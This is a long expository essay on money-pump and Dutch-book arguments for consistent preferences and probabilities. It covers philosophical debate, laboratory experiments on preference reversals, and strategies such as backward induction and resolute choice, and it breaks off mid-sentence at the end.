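A money pump can work without any uncertainty. The professor in Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* is choosing between three contracts. He prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship because it pays $1,000 more. But he cares more about rank when the difference in pay is only $500, so he prefers the associate post to the assistant one, and the full professorship to the associate one. He starts with the full professorship, and the dean charges $20 for each swap:

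| Swap | Gives up | Receives | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full professor, $5,000 | Assistant professor, $6,000 | $20 |
| 2 | Assistant professor, $6,000 | Associate professor, $5,500 | $40 |
| 3 | Associate professor, $5,500 | Full professor, $5,000 | $60 |

The dean can then begin again. The fees must be small enough that he still prefers each new contract after paying. He also prefers the full professorship to the same post minus $60, but the dean never offers him that choice.

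This can't happen to someone whose preferences fit a utility function. He accepts only swaps that raise his utility, and ending up with the same contract and $60 less would lower it, so he would refuse at least one of the swaps.

### Paying twice to move a switch

It is harder to see how anyone could make money from Allais's choices, because the two questions involve different lotteries. *The Allais Paradox* (2008), a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, combines them in one game. The first question is a choice between $24,000 for certain and a 33/34 chance of $27,000. The second multiplies both chances by 0.34, which gives a 34% chance of $24,000 or a 33% chance of $27,000. Suppose a man shows the common ratio effect by preferring the certain $24,000 in the first question and the chance of $27,000 in the second, and would pay a penny to get his preference in either.

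The game has a switch with two settings, A and B. At noon, the host rolls a hundred-sided die. If it shows more than 34, the game ends without a prize. Otherwise, he checks the switch at five past twelve. If it is set to A, he pays $24,000. If it is set to B, he rolls a 34-sided die and pays $27,000 unless it shows 34.

The switch starts at A, which before noon gives the player a 34% chance of $24,000. Setting B would give him a 0.34 × 33/34 = 33% chance of $27,000, which he prefers, so he pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the die then shows 12, A would give him $24,000 for certain and B only a 33/34 chance of $27,000, so he pays another penny to move the switch back to A.

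| First die | Result if he leaves the switch alone | Result if he follows his preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 35 to 100 | $0 | −$0.01 |
| 1 to 34 | $24,000 | $23,999.98 |

The player may still win a lot of money, because he was given the game for free. But whatever the die shows, he ends up with less than if he had never touched the switch.

The switch has no effect when the die shows more than 34, so under independence that possibility should not affect which setting the player prefers. A player who satisfies the axiom prefers the same setting before and after noon. He pays nothing if that setting is A, and if it is B he pays one penny and gets the gamble he wanted.

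### What the constructions assume

In each case, we assume that the victim always acts on their stated probabilities or preferences, considers one offer at a time, will pay at least some small amount for what they prefer, and cares only about the final outcome. The loss can disappear if any of these assumptions is false.

People don't always bet at the odds they believe. Ramsey observed that someone might be reluctant to bother with small bets, and many people won't risk a large sum even at good odds. The woman could keep both of her probabilities at 0.6 but insist on a margin of ten cents, buying either ticket for no more than 50 cents and selling it for no less than 70. At 50 cents each, the two tickets would cost her $1.00, and she would break even without correcting her beliefs. Similarly, the professor could refuse to deal with the dean, and the player could leave the switch alone.

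Considering the offers together also prevents the loss. A woman who looks at both tickets together can see that she would pay $1.20 for $1. The professor's offers arrive one after another, so he has to look ahead. If he knows that he would accept the third swap, he can see that the second would lead him back to the full professorship, $60 poorer. He prefers to stay an assistant professor, $20 poorer, so he accepts the first swap and stops there. The player who knows he will move the switch back after noon has no reason to pay to move it earlier. But a dean can still exploit a professor who looks ahead, by repeating the offers he refuses.

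The dean's scheme depends most on the third assumption. If the professor will swap contracts for free but never pay, he can go round the cycle for ever and lose only time. Gustafsson rules this out by assuming that anyone who prefers one thing to another would still prefer it if it were made slightly worse. If even the smallest coin is too much, the dean can ask the professor to accept a small chance of losing a coin instead, although the loss is then only probable. The bookmaker doesn't need a fee, because he profits from the ticket prices. If the woman declines a bet at 60 cents because it is merely fair, he can drop the price to 59 cents. Each ticket then looks like a bargain to her, but she still loses 18 cents on the pair.

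The remaining assumption is that the route to an outcome doesn't matter. A professor who enjoys bargaining may think $60 a reasonable price for an afternoon of it. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post would happily pay both pennies, and compared them to the cost of insurance. Regret can also prevent the loss. Suppose the player hates the thought of winning nothing after passing up a certain $24,000. He can foresee that setting B might lead to that, so he may prefer A before noon as well, and never pay. He might still choose the 33% chance of $27,000 in an ordinary lottery, where he would never know that he had been so close. His choices then don't break independence, because the two ways of winning nothing are different outcomes to him. Gustafsson's definition allows for this, since it counts everything the agent cares about as part of the outcome.

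As with money pumps, the bookmaker must not know more than his customer does, but he has to know her probabilities to choose the bets. Rabinowicz (2014) observes in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* that she must therefore know them too, and that it isn't always easy to tell how strongly one believes something.

### What a sure loss proves

The most direct reading of these arguments is that inconsistency is dangerous because somebody might exploit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes several problems with this reading. The agent may never meet a clever bookmaker, and a bookmaker who took the other side of the bets would give the agent a sure gain. If he bought both rain tickets from the woman at 60 cents each, she would receive $1.20 and owe him $1. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls the parallel argument, that people should be incoherent because it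 exposes them to sure gains, the "Czech book" argument.

Hájek solves this by assuming that people accept bets that are better than fair, as well as fair ones. Suppose the woman were coherent and gave rain 0.6 and no rain 0.4. She would still sell both tickets at 60 cents, since that price is fair for the rain ticket and better than fair for the other, and she would make the same 20 cents. Coherent people can therefore make sure gains too, but only incoherent people are exposed to Dutch books.

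Even so, a person exposed to a sure loss is not always unreasonable. Suppose a man has never heard that mathematicians proved Fermat's Last Theorem, a famous claim about whole numbers, and gives it a probability of 0.9. He would sell a ticket that pays $1 if the theorem is true for 90 cents, and he would be certain to lose 10 cents. If the rules require every necessary truth to have a probability of 1, he is incoherent, but 0.9 may be a sensible response to his evidence.

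Sensible doubts about one's own future judgement can have the same effect. Rabinowicz gives an example from the philosopher David Christensen, which we can fill in with a football match. In the afternoon, a woman thinks there is a 1/5 chance that by evening she will be too gloomy about her team and give it no more than a 1/2 chance of winning. If that happens, she thinks now, its real chance will be 3/4. A bookmaker sells her two tickets at these odds:

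- For $1, a ticket that pays $5 if she turns gloomy.
- For $15, a ticket that pays $20 if the team wins, with a refund if she doesn't turn gloomy.

If she stays cheerful, she gets the $15 back and loses the $1. If she turns gloomy, she makes $4 on the first ticket, but by then she is willing to sell the second for $10, so she loses $5 on it. Either way, she loses $1. Yet there may be nothing wrong with her afternoon beliefs, since people sometimes have good reason to expect their judgement to get worse.

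Other philosophers think the loss only illustrates an existing fault. Ramsey wrote in 1926 that if someone's beliefs broke the laws of probability, his choices would "depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him", which he called absurd. He mentioned the cunning bettor only after that. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, develops this interpretation and says the betting dramatizes the fault. He calls the fault "divided-mind inconsistency", which means valuing the same thing in two different ways at the same time. The two rain tickets together amount to a dollar, but the woman values them at $1.20 when she prices them separately. Her valuations would conflict even if nobody offered her a bet. Armendt doesn't think this makes her crazy or blameworthy, and he accepts that other considerations can outweigh the fault.

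This avoids the objection that bookmakers are rare, but it assumes that a set of bets is worth the sum of its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might accept either of two $2 bets but refuse to make both, because losing both would leave him without the fare. He values the pair differently from the sum of the two bets, and that isn't inconsistent. Adding up the values is more reasonable for small bets between people with plenty of money, and Armendt thinks it generally is. The man who doubts Fermat's Last Theorem is a harder case for Armendt, because the man has made only one judgement, so there may be no second valuation for it to conflict with.

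In *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, Christensen (2001) raises the more general worry that Dutch book arguments depend on a connection between beliefs and preferences, although preferences are not clearly relevant to whether a belief is justified. He later tried to weaken the connection by considering a "simple agent" who cares only about money and values every dollar equally. If her beliefs make a set of losing bets look fair, he argued, the fault must lie in the beliefs, and the same beliefs would be faulty in anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the fault could lie in the combination of her beliefs and her preferences.

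The philosopher Isaac Levi thinks preference cycles are irrational because they prevent a rational choice from all the options at once, not because of money pumps. If the dean put all three contracts on the desk, the professor would prefer another contract to any he picked. Rabinowicz disagrees, because the professor might have a sensible way of choosing from all three that can't be inferred from his preferences between pairs. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the agent has such a way of choosing and vicious if not. Even a benign cycle exposes the professor to the pump, since the dean offers him only two contracts at a time.

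Levi also denies that a loss spread over several decisions shows irrationality. At the first offer, the professor can predict what he will do later but can't control it, so he can't choose at that moment to refuse every offer. In Levi's view, the $60 is a tax on having such preferences, and changing them to avoid it would be like the fox in the fable deciding that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

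Rabinowicz accepts the comparison with a tax but draws a different conclusion. All these losses depend on the victim making decisions separately, except in cases like the man's single bet on Fermat's Last Theorem, where the victim fails to recognise a logical or mathematical truth. Sure-loss arguments therefore give an agent a reason to be coherent if it is going to make its decisions one at a time, and that reason is stronger the harder it would be to make them jointly. Considering two tickets on the same counter together takes little effort, but settling a series of future choices in advance and then keeping to the plan is much harder. Rabinowicz therefore finds the arguments about sequences of offers more compelling than the classic Dutch book, in which all the bets are available at once.

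## What people do when someone tries to exploit them

A money pump works only on someone who accepts every trade that fits their preferences. People can stop trading, change an answer or refuse to trade at all. Some researchers have run money pumps on people, and others have pointed out people's inconsistencies and let them revise their choices.

### A money pump in an interview

Sarah Lichtenstein tried a money pump on a male college student who had shown preference reversal, choosing one bet but putting a higher price on the other. The transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic gives the two bets, with prizes in points, and the prices he named on three occasions:

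| Bet | Win | Lose | Average | His prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,600 with probability 11/36 | 150 with probability 25/36 | 385 | 500, 650, 550 |
| B | 400 with probability 35/36 | 100 with probability 1/36 | 386 | 400, 400, 400 |

He had chosen bet B over bet A all three times. When Lichtenstein asked about his latest price for bet A, he said he had about a 1/3 chance of winning and 550 was about a third. A third of the 1,600 points he could win is 533, so he had apparently forgotten the 150 points he would probably lose. He had priced bet B at 400, the most he could win from it, and said he would have gone higher if he could.

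Lichtenstein told him that some people would call this pattern unreasonable. He agreed that it was strange, but he had "no qualms" about it. She then suggested three trades:

1. She sells him bet A for 550 points, the price he had put on it.
2. She offers him bet B in exchange for bet A, and he accepts because he sees bet B as a sure thing.
3. She buys bet B from him for 401 points, one more than his price.

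He ended up with no bet and 149 fewer points. Before the third trade, he had noticed that he was losing money, but he still agreed to sell. Then he laughed and asked how many times they were going to do this. Lichtenstein said she could continue indefinitely if he stuck to his answers.

He was now willing to change an answer, but he couldn't find one he thought was wrong. Pricing bet A at 399 would have made him consistent, but he thought the bet was worth more. He could also have chosen bet A over bet B, but he said he wouldn't be happier playing it. The interview ended with all three answers unchanged. Refusing to repeat the trades would have limited his loss to 149 points, but his preferences would still have been inconsistent.

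### Losing real money

Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) ran a similar pump with real money in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) describes the design in a review of such experiments. Each participant received $7, chose between the bets in six pairs, and put a price on all twelve bets. The experimenters didn't mention a money pump, but they warned participants that the experimenters might make any trade consistent with the participants' answers.

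They then carried out one round of trades for every pair on which someone had reversed. Suppose a woman chose the P bet, which offers a likely but modest prize, over the $ bet, which offers a larger but less likely one, yet priced the P bet at $3 and the $ bet at $5. The experimenters sold her the $ bet for $5, swapped it for the P bet, and bought the P bet back for $3, so she lost $2. She then went through the whole procedure again. Other participants also made all the decisions twice, but nobody exploited them in between.

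| | Reversals per person, first run | Reversals per person, second run | Average size, first run | Average size, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not exploited | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |
| Exploited | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |

The size of a reversal is the gap between the two prices, which is also what the victim loses in one round of trades. Multiplying the number of reversals by their average size gives a rough estimate of how much a trader could take from each person. This estimate fell by 64% in the exploited group, from about $7.90 to $2.80, and by 37% in the other group, from about $9.10 to $5.70. So practice alone made people harder to exploit, and losing money seems to have added to the effect.

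The number of reversals is weaker evidence. The exploited group finished with about as many reversals as the other group, and its total fell further only because it started higher. Some of that fall could be due to chance, since a group with an unusually high score on one occasion tends to score lower on the next.

A person might also refuse the first trade in the pump, because she might not be willing to pay $5 for a bet that she wouldn't sell for less than $5. Berg and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a different way of asking for prices, and got much the same results.

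Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, made the money pump easier to notice. They showed 83 people one pair of bets at a time and asked which bet they preferred and what a fair price for each would be. Anyone who preferred one bet but put a higher price on the other lost money immediately in a round of trades, then repeated the same pair until their answers were consistent before moving on to the next.

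On the first pair, 29 people reversed, and they took an average of 1.7 rounds to stop. The number who reversed fell to 16 on the second pair and 7 on the third. Before the third pair, 40 people had lost money at least once, and only one of them reversed on it, compared with 6 of the 43 who had never lost money. People therefore seem to have learned mostly from their own losses, usually after one or two.

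The lesson can carry over to other decisions. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes two later studies by Todd Cherry, Jason Shogren and others. In the first, people who had been through a money pump also became more consistent about imaginary gambles with prizes such as seeing a grizzly bear, mainly because they put lower prices on the $ bets. In the second, the researchers got similar results by explaining money pumps with made-up examples, without taking any money.

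### Consistent answers and better judgement

People who stop reversing may not have a better idea of what the bets are worth to them. Braga points out that Chu and Chu's participants had no chance of playing the bets, so it didn't matter which one they preferred. They could avoid losing money by naming either bet as their favourite and giving it the higher price. A participant who priced her favourite at $9 and the other bet at $8 was as safe as one who had thought carefully about both.

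Experiments with markets raise a similar problem. In 1996 James Cox and David Grether had groups of five people sell bets in repeated auctions. The person who asked for the least sold the bet at the second-lowest asking price, and the other four had to play it. In the first auction, people who chose a P bet priced the $ bet higher 75% of the time. By the fifth, this had fallen to 28%. However, people who chose a $ bet made the opposite reversal more often, pricing the P bet higher 33% of the time, up from 8%.

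Loomes and colleagues suspected that the auction itself was pulling prices down. The market price was the second-lowest of five, which is below the median, so people who took it as a hint would ask for less next time. They could lower their price more for the $ bet, because its large prize makes a wide range of prices seem reasonable. The usual reversals would then become less common even if nobody had learned anything about their own preferences.

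To avoid this, the researchers set the market price at the middle of the group's offers. They ran six rounds of buying and selling with 175 people, who chose between the bets at the end:

| | Usual reversals | Opposite reversals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling, round 1 | 49 | 10 | 59 |
| Selling, round 6 | 42 | 19 | 61 |
| Buying, round 1 | 39 | 10 | 49 |
| Buying, round 6 | 41 | 12 | 53 |

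Experience in this market didn't reduce the total number of reversals. The participants did learn something, though, because they became less prone to another inconsistency, asking far more for a bet than they would pay for it.

Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, found that people cut their prices after a bad result in the market, but found little sign of the drift towards market prices that Loomes and colleagues had suspected. After some experience, the usual reversals disappeared. If the experiment had stopped there, the researchers might have concluded that markets make people consistent. But with more experience, people began to show the opposite reversal, tending to price the P bet higher even when they had chosen the $ bet.

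In *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Kim and Hoffman let some people learn about the bets before making any decisions. They had 42 people watch someone play each bet ten times, while another 35 went straight to the decisions. The bets were the pair from the earlier example of preference reversal, with top prizes of $4 for the P bet and $16 for the $ bet.

Among people who chose the P bet and priced the two bets differently, 9 of 16 (56%) priced the $ bet higher without a demonstration, and 7 of 26 (27%) did after one. Nobody had exploited them, so people may reverse less once they have seen how often a bet wins and loses. But the groups were small, and the usual reversal was still more common than the opposite one.

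The prices are another reason for caution. After the demonstration, people who chose the P bet wanted an average of $5.16 for it, although it could never pay more than $4. A few erratic answers, which the researchers counted as $9.99, may have raised the average, but many of these participants could still have passed the consistency test while badly overpricing the bet.

### Correcting choices without losing money

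In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked whether people would correct their choices without anyone taking their money. They showed 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, six rules for choosing between gambles, including transitivity, independence and never taking a gamble that is worse in every respect. For each rule, participants decided whether to have a choice made for them using the rule or to make it themselves, and either decision could affect their pay.

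About 85% of participants accepted each rule. Some might have agreed with whatever the researchers showed them, so the experiment also included the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A". Only about 10% accepted these.

The participants then chose between gambles that earlier researchers had found likely to produce violations. Of those who had accepted independence, 75% broke it at least once, and 43% of those who had accepted transitivity broke that rule. People who accepted a rule were no less likely to break it than people who hadn't.

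Finally, the researchers showed each participant the rules they had accepted next to the choices that broke them. The participant could change the choices, give up the rule, do both or leave everything alone. They responded as follows:

| Response | Share of violations |
|---|---|
| Changed the choices to fit the rule | 47% |
| Gave up the rule and kept the choices | 13% |
| Left the conflict unresolved | 37% |

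In the few remaining cases, people made some other combination of changes. When people resolved a conflict, they were more than three times as likely to keep the rule as to keep their original choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck treat the 47% as mistakes by the person's own standards. These figures combine all six rules, so they don't measure support for independence or transitivity alone.

Earlier evidence pointed the other way. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky gave people explicit arguments for independence, but people kept violating it. However, the study had only 29 participants, and the choices were imaginary. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people compared their choices with a rule they had already accepted, which may be more persuasive than someone else's argument.

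Some people may still have revised their answers to look consistent. In a shorter online experiment about independence, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people with lower scores on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to make their choices consistent. Perhaps they had made more careless mistakes, or gave way more easily when they saw a conflict. The researchers consider this result only suggestive.

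Even a sincere correction doesn't give someone a utility function. Participants dealt with each conflict separately, and changing a choice to satisfy one rule could break another they had accepted. They also left more than a third of the conflicts unresolved, like the student who saw that his prices were inconsistent but wouldn't change any of them.

### How much a trader could take

People can lose very little money by being inconsistent when nobody exploits them. Braga reports Glenn Harrison's estimate that people in one preference reversal experiment lost an average of 0.64 cents per decision by answering inconsistently. Only one decision in 18 counted for money, so the average loss was about 12 cents per decision that counted. Braga argues that the true figure could be several times larger, because Harrison could calculate only the part of each pricing error that showed up as an inconsistency.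 In the first run of Berg and colleagues' pump, however, people lost an average of $3.27 per reversal.

In 2011 the economists Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum proposed a way to estimate what a trader could take from ordinary shoppers. Suppose coffee costs $2 a packet and tea $1 in one month, and the prices are the other way round in the next. A household buys these baskets:

| | Basket bought | Price paid | Price of the other month's basket |
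|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 5 coffee, 4 tea | $14 | $13 |
| Second month | 4 coffee, 5 tea | $14 | $13 |

Each month, the household could have bought the other basket and saved a dollar. If its tastes haven't changed, it seems to prefer each basket to the other. A trader who knew this in advance could buy each basket in the month when it cost $13 and sell it to the household in the month when it cost $14, provided the goods would keep and the trader could borrow them where necessary. The money pump index is the trader's profit as a share of what the household spends, so here it is

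($1 + $1) / ($14 + $14) = 7%.

For longer cycles, the calculation adds up the savings at each step in the same way. Echenique, Lee and Shum applied it to about two years of food purchases by 494 American households. They found many inconsistencies, with an average index of around 6%, and judged them mild.

A trader could not easily collect that 6%, because he would have to predict what each household was going to buy and stop it from going to another shop. Some of the inconsistencies may not reflect circular preferences. A family might buy more tea in a month when a grandparent is visiting, or buy less coffee because it still has some in the cupboard.

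Other sellers can also protect an inconsistent customer. In 2007 David Laibson and Leeat Yariv argued that competition prevents many forms of exploitation that would work for a monopolist. The professor with circular preferences lost $60 because he could change his contract only through one dean, who charged $20 each time. If other deans could offer the same swaps, they would undercut each other until the fee covered only the paperwork. The professor might still cycle through the contracts, but nobody would make much money from it. This protection depends on customers noticing the cheaper offers and being free to take them.

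### Why money pumps are hard to find

In his philosophy dissertation *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) observes that people have circular preferences, but "we never hear about people who get money pumped". One possible reason is that nobody offers them the necessary trades. Beckstead finds it more plausible that people don't act on their preferences as inflexibly as the money-pump argument assumes. When they see that they're about to lose money, they change their preferences or stop acting on some of them. He concludes that money pumps are not a practical danger for humans.

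Beckstead defends using principles that he knows are inconsistent. He accepts that someone who is open to a money pump may not be perfectly rational, but argues that this doesn't mean a better set of principles is available. Physicists use quantum mechanics and general relativity although the two theories conflict, and rely on each where they are confident it works. If a country discovered a contradiction in its laws, it wouldn't replace them with just any consistent code.

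The experiments mostly support his account of what happens when people recognise a pump. The student saw the problem during the first round, and most of Chu and Chu's participants needed only one or two rounds. But many people lost money before they adapted, and Berg and colleagues' participants were still reversing on more than a quarter of the pairs after a full round of losses. These pumps were also unusually easy to spot, because the same trader bought and sold the same bets within minutes and victims could count their losses as they happened.

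Loomes and colleagues explain people's safety in everyday life differently. They say that obvious money pumps outside the laboratory are usually found only in confidence tricks, which people avoid through simple habits, such as ignoring unexpected offers at the door or by email. Someone who never answers the door to a salesman doesn't need to notice a pump or have consistent preferences to avoid being exploited by him. This combines Beckstead's two reasons, because the person refuses to deal before anyone can make the offers.

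Extended warranties may look like a counterexample. Suppose a woman with plenty of savings buys a $500 television and a $75 warranty, and the television has a 5% chance of needing replacement while the warranty lasts. The warranty pays out $25 on average, so she can expect to lose $50. If she also buys lottery tickets, she is paying to avoid one risk and to take another. Shops and lotteries can profit steadily from customers like her, most of whom may never notice anything wrong.

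But this isn't a money pump, because the loss isn't certain. If the television breaks, the woman is $425 better off for having bought the warranty, and she might win the lottery. She also gets peace of mind, which may be worth $50 to her. Warranties show that people who refuse obvious money pumps can still lose money on average because of their attitudes to risk.

A closer example would be a man who buys a games console for $500, sells it to a friend for $300 when his rent is due, and buys another a few months later. Each round leaves him with no console and $200 less, though he has had some time to play. Each trade seems sensible to him when he makes it, and the friend needs no special knowledge of his preferences. Perhaps he changes his mind, or thinks a few months of games are worth $200. But if he regrets the pattern whenever he adds up what it has cost him, it is very like a money pump.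 He could go on for years without noticing the pattern, and neither he nor his friend would be likely to call it a money pump.

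## Ways to refuse losing trades, and what they cost

The man with the games console could protect himself by resolving never to buy back something he has sold. Rules like this can prevent sure losses, but to follow them he may have to remember past trades, predict future offers or keep a promise to himself. He will also sometimes turn down a trade that would have benefited him.

### Refusing to go round again

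Suppose the professor with circular preferences keeps a list of the contracts he has held and the fees he has paid. He refuses any swap that would return him to a contract on the list with less money than when he held it before.

This stops the dean at the third swap. The professor keeps the associate post and has paid $40 instead of $60. But he prefers the full professorship he started with to the associate post, even before counting the fees. He would have done better to stop after one swap, as an assistant professor, but he can't tell from a list of past trades what the dean will offer next.

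The dean can also disguise the last offer by dropping the fee and offering a full professorship at $4,980, which isn't on the list. The professor then needs a broader rule, such as refusing any contract that is plainly worse than one he has given up. But broader rules also block sensible trades. A family might sell its car before a year abroad and buy a similar one for $500 more on its return. This loses money, but it is sensible because the family had no use for the car while it was away.

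Long loops are harder to notice. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* describes a cycle of a hundred options compared in a hundred respects. Each option is better than the one before it in 99 respects, and the first is better than the last in 99 respects. A person who prefers whichever option is better in most respects would see every swap as an improvement in almost every respect. At $20 a swap, she would pay $1,980 to get from the first option to the last, and the next swap would take her back to the first.

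In a discussion on LessWrong, one participant expected people to defend circular preferences by saying "I'd catch on after a round or two and quit talking to you," but thought this would fail because a group of traders could split the trades among themselves and spread them over years. Someone else suggested watching for losses, whoever causes them. The professor's list does this, since it records contracts and payments, not who offered them. But he would have to keep it for years and check every trade against it.

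Catching on after one round also helps more against some schemes than others. The dean can start again at once, because his swaps return both men to where they started. In the game with the switch, the die has already landed by the time the player has paid both pennies, so the host can't collect again until another game begins. Stuart Armstrong (2009), in *Money pumping*, calls the dean's kind of scheme a strong money pump and the host's a weak one. He shows that someone who satisfies every axiom except independence is exposed only to weak pumps. These take less money, but the first loss helps the victim only if he recognises the next game as the same trick.

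### Refusing to bet at all

A person who never bets can't lose anything to a bookmaker. *Weird Things About Money*, a post on LessWrong, points out that Dutch book arguments assume agents will accept any bet with an expected value of zero or more. The woman who gave probabilities of 0.6 to both rain and no rain could protect herself by declining such bets. She wouldn't need memory, foresight or even the knowledge that her probabilities were inconsistent.

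However, she would also miss good bets. Suppose a friend offers her 100 tosses of a fair coin, paying her $15 for each head and charging her $10 for each tail. She would gain $250 on average, and would lose money overall only if fewer than 40 tosses came up heads, which has a probability of about 2%. If the bookmaker also offered her the losing pair of rain tickets 100 times, and she would lose 20 cents each time, refusing every bet would save her $20 but give up an average gain of $250.

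She would give up less by insisting on a margin of ten cents a ticket, because she would miss only the bets that are slightly in her favour. But the margin has to match the size of the inconsistency. If she had given both rain and no rain a probability of 0.8, she would need a margin of 30 cents on each ticket, and she can't work that out without examining her probabilities.

Refusing all trades has a similar drawback. A professor who never swaps contracts can't be money-pumped by the dean, but he would also turn down a certain gain, such as his own contract with another $500 added to the salary. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* includes the claim that many systems avoid money pumps but far fewer take every certain gain.

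Many decisions can't be refused. A patient who puts off deciding about an operation goes without it, and a woman leaving the house either takes an umbrella or doesn't. Suppose that carrying an umbrella costs her $1.10 worth of trouble and saves her $2 worth of damage if it rains. Watering the garden costs the same and saves $2 worth of plants if it stays dry. If she gives rain a probability of 0.6 and dry weather a probability of 0.6 too, she expects each precaution to save her $1.20, so she takes both. She has spent $2.20 to save $2, whatever the weather. This is the same loss as with the two rain tickets, but she can't avoid it by refusing to bet with a bookmaker.

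### Looking ahead

Someone who knows what offers are coming can start with the last one, work out how he would respond, and then reason back one step at a time. Philosophers and economists call this backward induction. The player with the switch begins with what he will want after noon. If he is still in the game, he will prefer the certain $24,000, so he will make sure that the switch is at A:

| Before noon | After noon, if he is still in the game | What he gets overall |
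|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch at A | Leaves it alone | A 34% chance of $24,000 |
| Pays a penny to move it to B | Pays a penny to move it back | The same chance, minus one or two pennies |

Because he looks ahead, he leaves the switch alone and avoids the sure loss of a penny or two. But he doesn't get the lottery he would have preferred before noon, a 33% chance of $27,000. That lottery pays $8,910 on average, compared with $8,160 for the one he ends up with.

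He might pay to get that gamble. In a version of the game based on Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*, the switch starts at B and the player can move it for free after noon. Before noon, the host offers to lock it at B for a penny. The player knows that without the lock he will move the switch to A, so he is choosing between a 34% chance of $24,000 and a 33% chance of $27,000, minus a penny. He prefers the second, so he pays. Whatever the die shows, he ends up a penny worse off than if he had refused the lock and left the switch at B.

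People often pay for this kind of protection against themselves, for example by choosing a savings account that charges for early withdrawals. The protection can be worth paying for if the temptation would exist anyway, but here the host provides both the temptation and the protection against it.

Foresight protects the professor only if the dean gives up after a refusal. Rabinowicz asks what happens if the dean is persistent and the professor knows it. Suppose they will meet three times. At each meeting, the dean offers the next contract in the cycle for $20, and if the professor refuses, he makes the same offer next time. The professor works out the consequences of every choice, starting with the last meeting:

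| Meeting | Swaps so far | Final result if he accepts | Final result if he refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | Full professor, −$60 | Associate, −$40 |
| 3 | 1 | Associate, −$40 | Assistant, −$20 |
| 3 | 0 | Assistant, −$20 | Full professor, no fees |
| 2 | 1 | Full professor, −$60 | Associate, −$40 |
| 2 | 0 | Associate, −$40 | Assistant, −$20 |
| 1 | 0 | Full professor, −$60 | Associate, −$40 |

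In every row, he prefers the result of accepting. At the third meeting, no more offers will follow, so he swaps what he has for anything he prefers. At the second, he knows that he will accept the next offer, so refusing now would only mean one fewer swap. The same is true at the first meeting. He accepts all three offers and pays $60 to get back to where he started, although he foresaw this. If he had refused all three, he would have kept the full professorship for free, but he never faces a choice between keeping it for free and paying $60 for it.

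This works for any number of meetings. If the professor expects to accept every later offer, accepting now will leave him one step further round the cycle than refusing would, which he always prefers. With 30 meetings, he would go round ten times and lose $600, as long as the fees never grew large enough to change his preferences. But he has to know which meeting is the last, because his reasoning starts there.

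There is a weak point in the reasoning. The professor can reach the last meeting without having made a swap only if he has twice refused when he had concluded that he should accept. After that, he might reasonably doubt that he would choose sensibly at the last meeting. Gustafsson avoids this problem by having the dean ask for money at the start:

1. The dean offers to leave the professor alone, with his full professorship, for $20.
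2. If the professor refuses, the dean offers him the associate post for free.
3. If he refuses that too, the dean offers him the assistant post for free.

Accepting any offer ends the game. The professor would accept the assistant post at the third step, because he prefers it to the full professorship. At the second step he would therefore be choosing between the associate and assistant posts, and he would take the associate one. So at the first step he is choosing between the associate post and a full professorship minus $20. He prefers the full professorship even with the $20 loss, so he pays to keep the post he already had. That ends the game, so the argument doesn't depend on how he would reason after a mistake.

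A persistent bookmaker can similarly exploit the football fan who thinks there is a 1/5 chance that she will be too gloomy about her team by the evening. Even if she refuses the two tickets he offers her in the afternoon, he can still offer her $10 in the evening, if she has turned gloomy, in return for a promise to pay him $20 if the team wins. She will accept, because by then she will think the team has only a 1/2 chance. In the afternoon she thinks the team's chance in that case would really be 3/4, so she expects that trade to lose her an average of 0.75 × $20 − $10 = $5.

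So if she refuses the tickets, she expects to lose 1/5 × $5 = $1 on average. If she buys them, she loses $1 whatever happens. The averages are the same, so the bookmaker can persuade her to buy by giving her ten cents for each ticket she takes. She then knowingly accepts a sure loss, because the tickets insure her against what she will do in the evening. Rabinowicz quotes the philosopher Brian Skyrms on this sort of case: "Seeing it coming does not help."

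### Keeping to a plan

The player and the professor get into difficulty because they treat their later choices as something they can predict but not control. The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed an alternative called resolute choice. A resolute agent compares all the outcomes it could reach, picks a plan that leads to the best one and carries it out, even where it would otherwise have chosen differently. A resolute player moves the switch to B and leaves it there, which gets him the gamble he wanted. A resolute professor might decide to accept one swap and refuse the rest, but to do this he needs a way of choosing among all the contracts at once. If his cycle is vicious in Rabinowicz's sense, he has no way of doing so, and therefore no best plan to adopt.

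The economist Mark Machina defended a similar idea with the example of a mother who has one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. Abigail wins the toss, and Benjamin argues that his mother should toss again, since she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat. She can reply that he has had his chance. In the same way, the player can say at five past twelve that he chose a gamble on the whole game, and that the risks he has already run are part of it.

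A resolute agent has to know what offers are coming, remember its plan, and do more computation. An agent that considers only what can still happen can break a long problem into parts and find the best response to each situation separately. If the best response also depends on how the agent got there and what might have happened instead, the agent may have to compare whole plans, and the number of plans grows very quickly as the problem gets longer.

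The main objection concerns the moment when the player would rather abandon his plan. He has left the switch at B, the die has shown 12, and he now prefers the certain $24,000. Gustafsson considers several ways in which he might keep to the plan, and rejects them all as answers to the money-pump argument:

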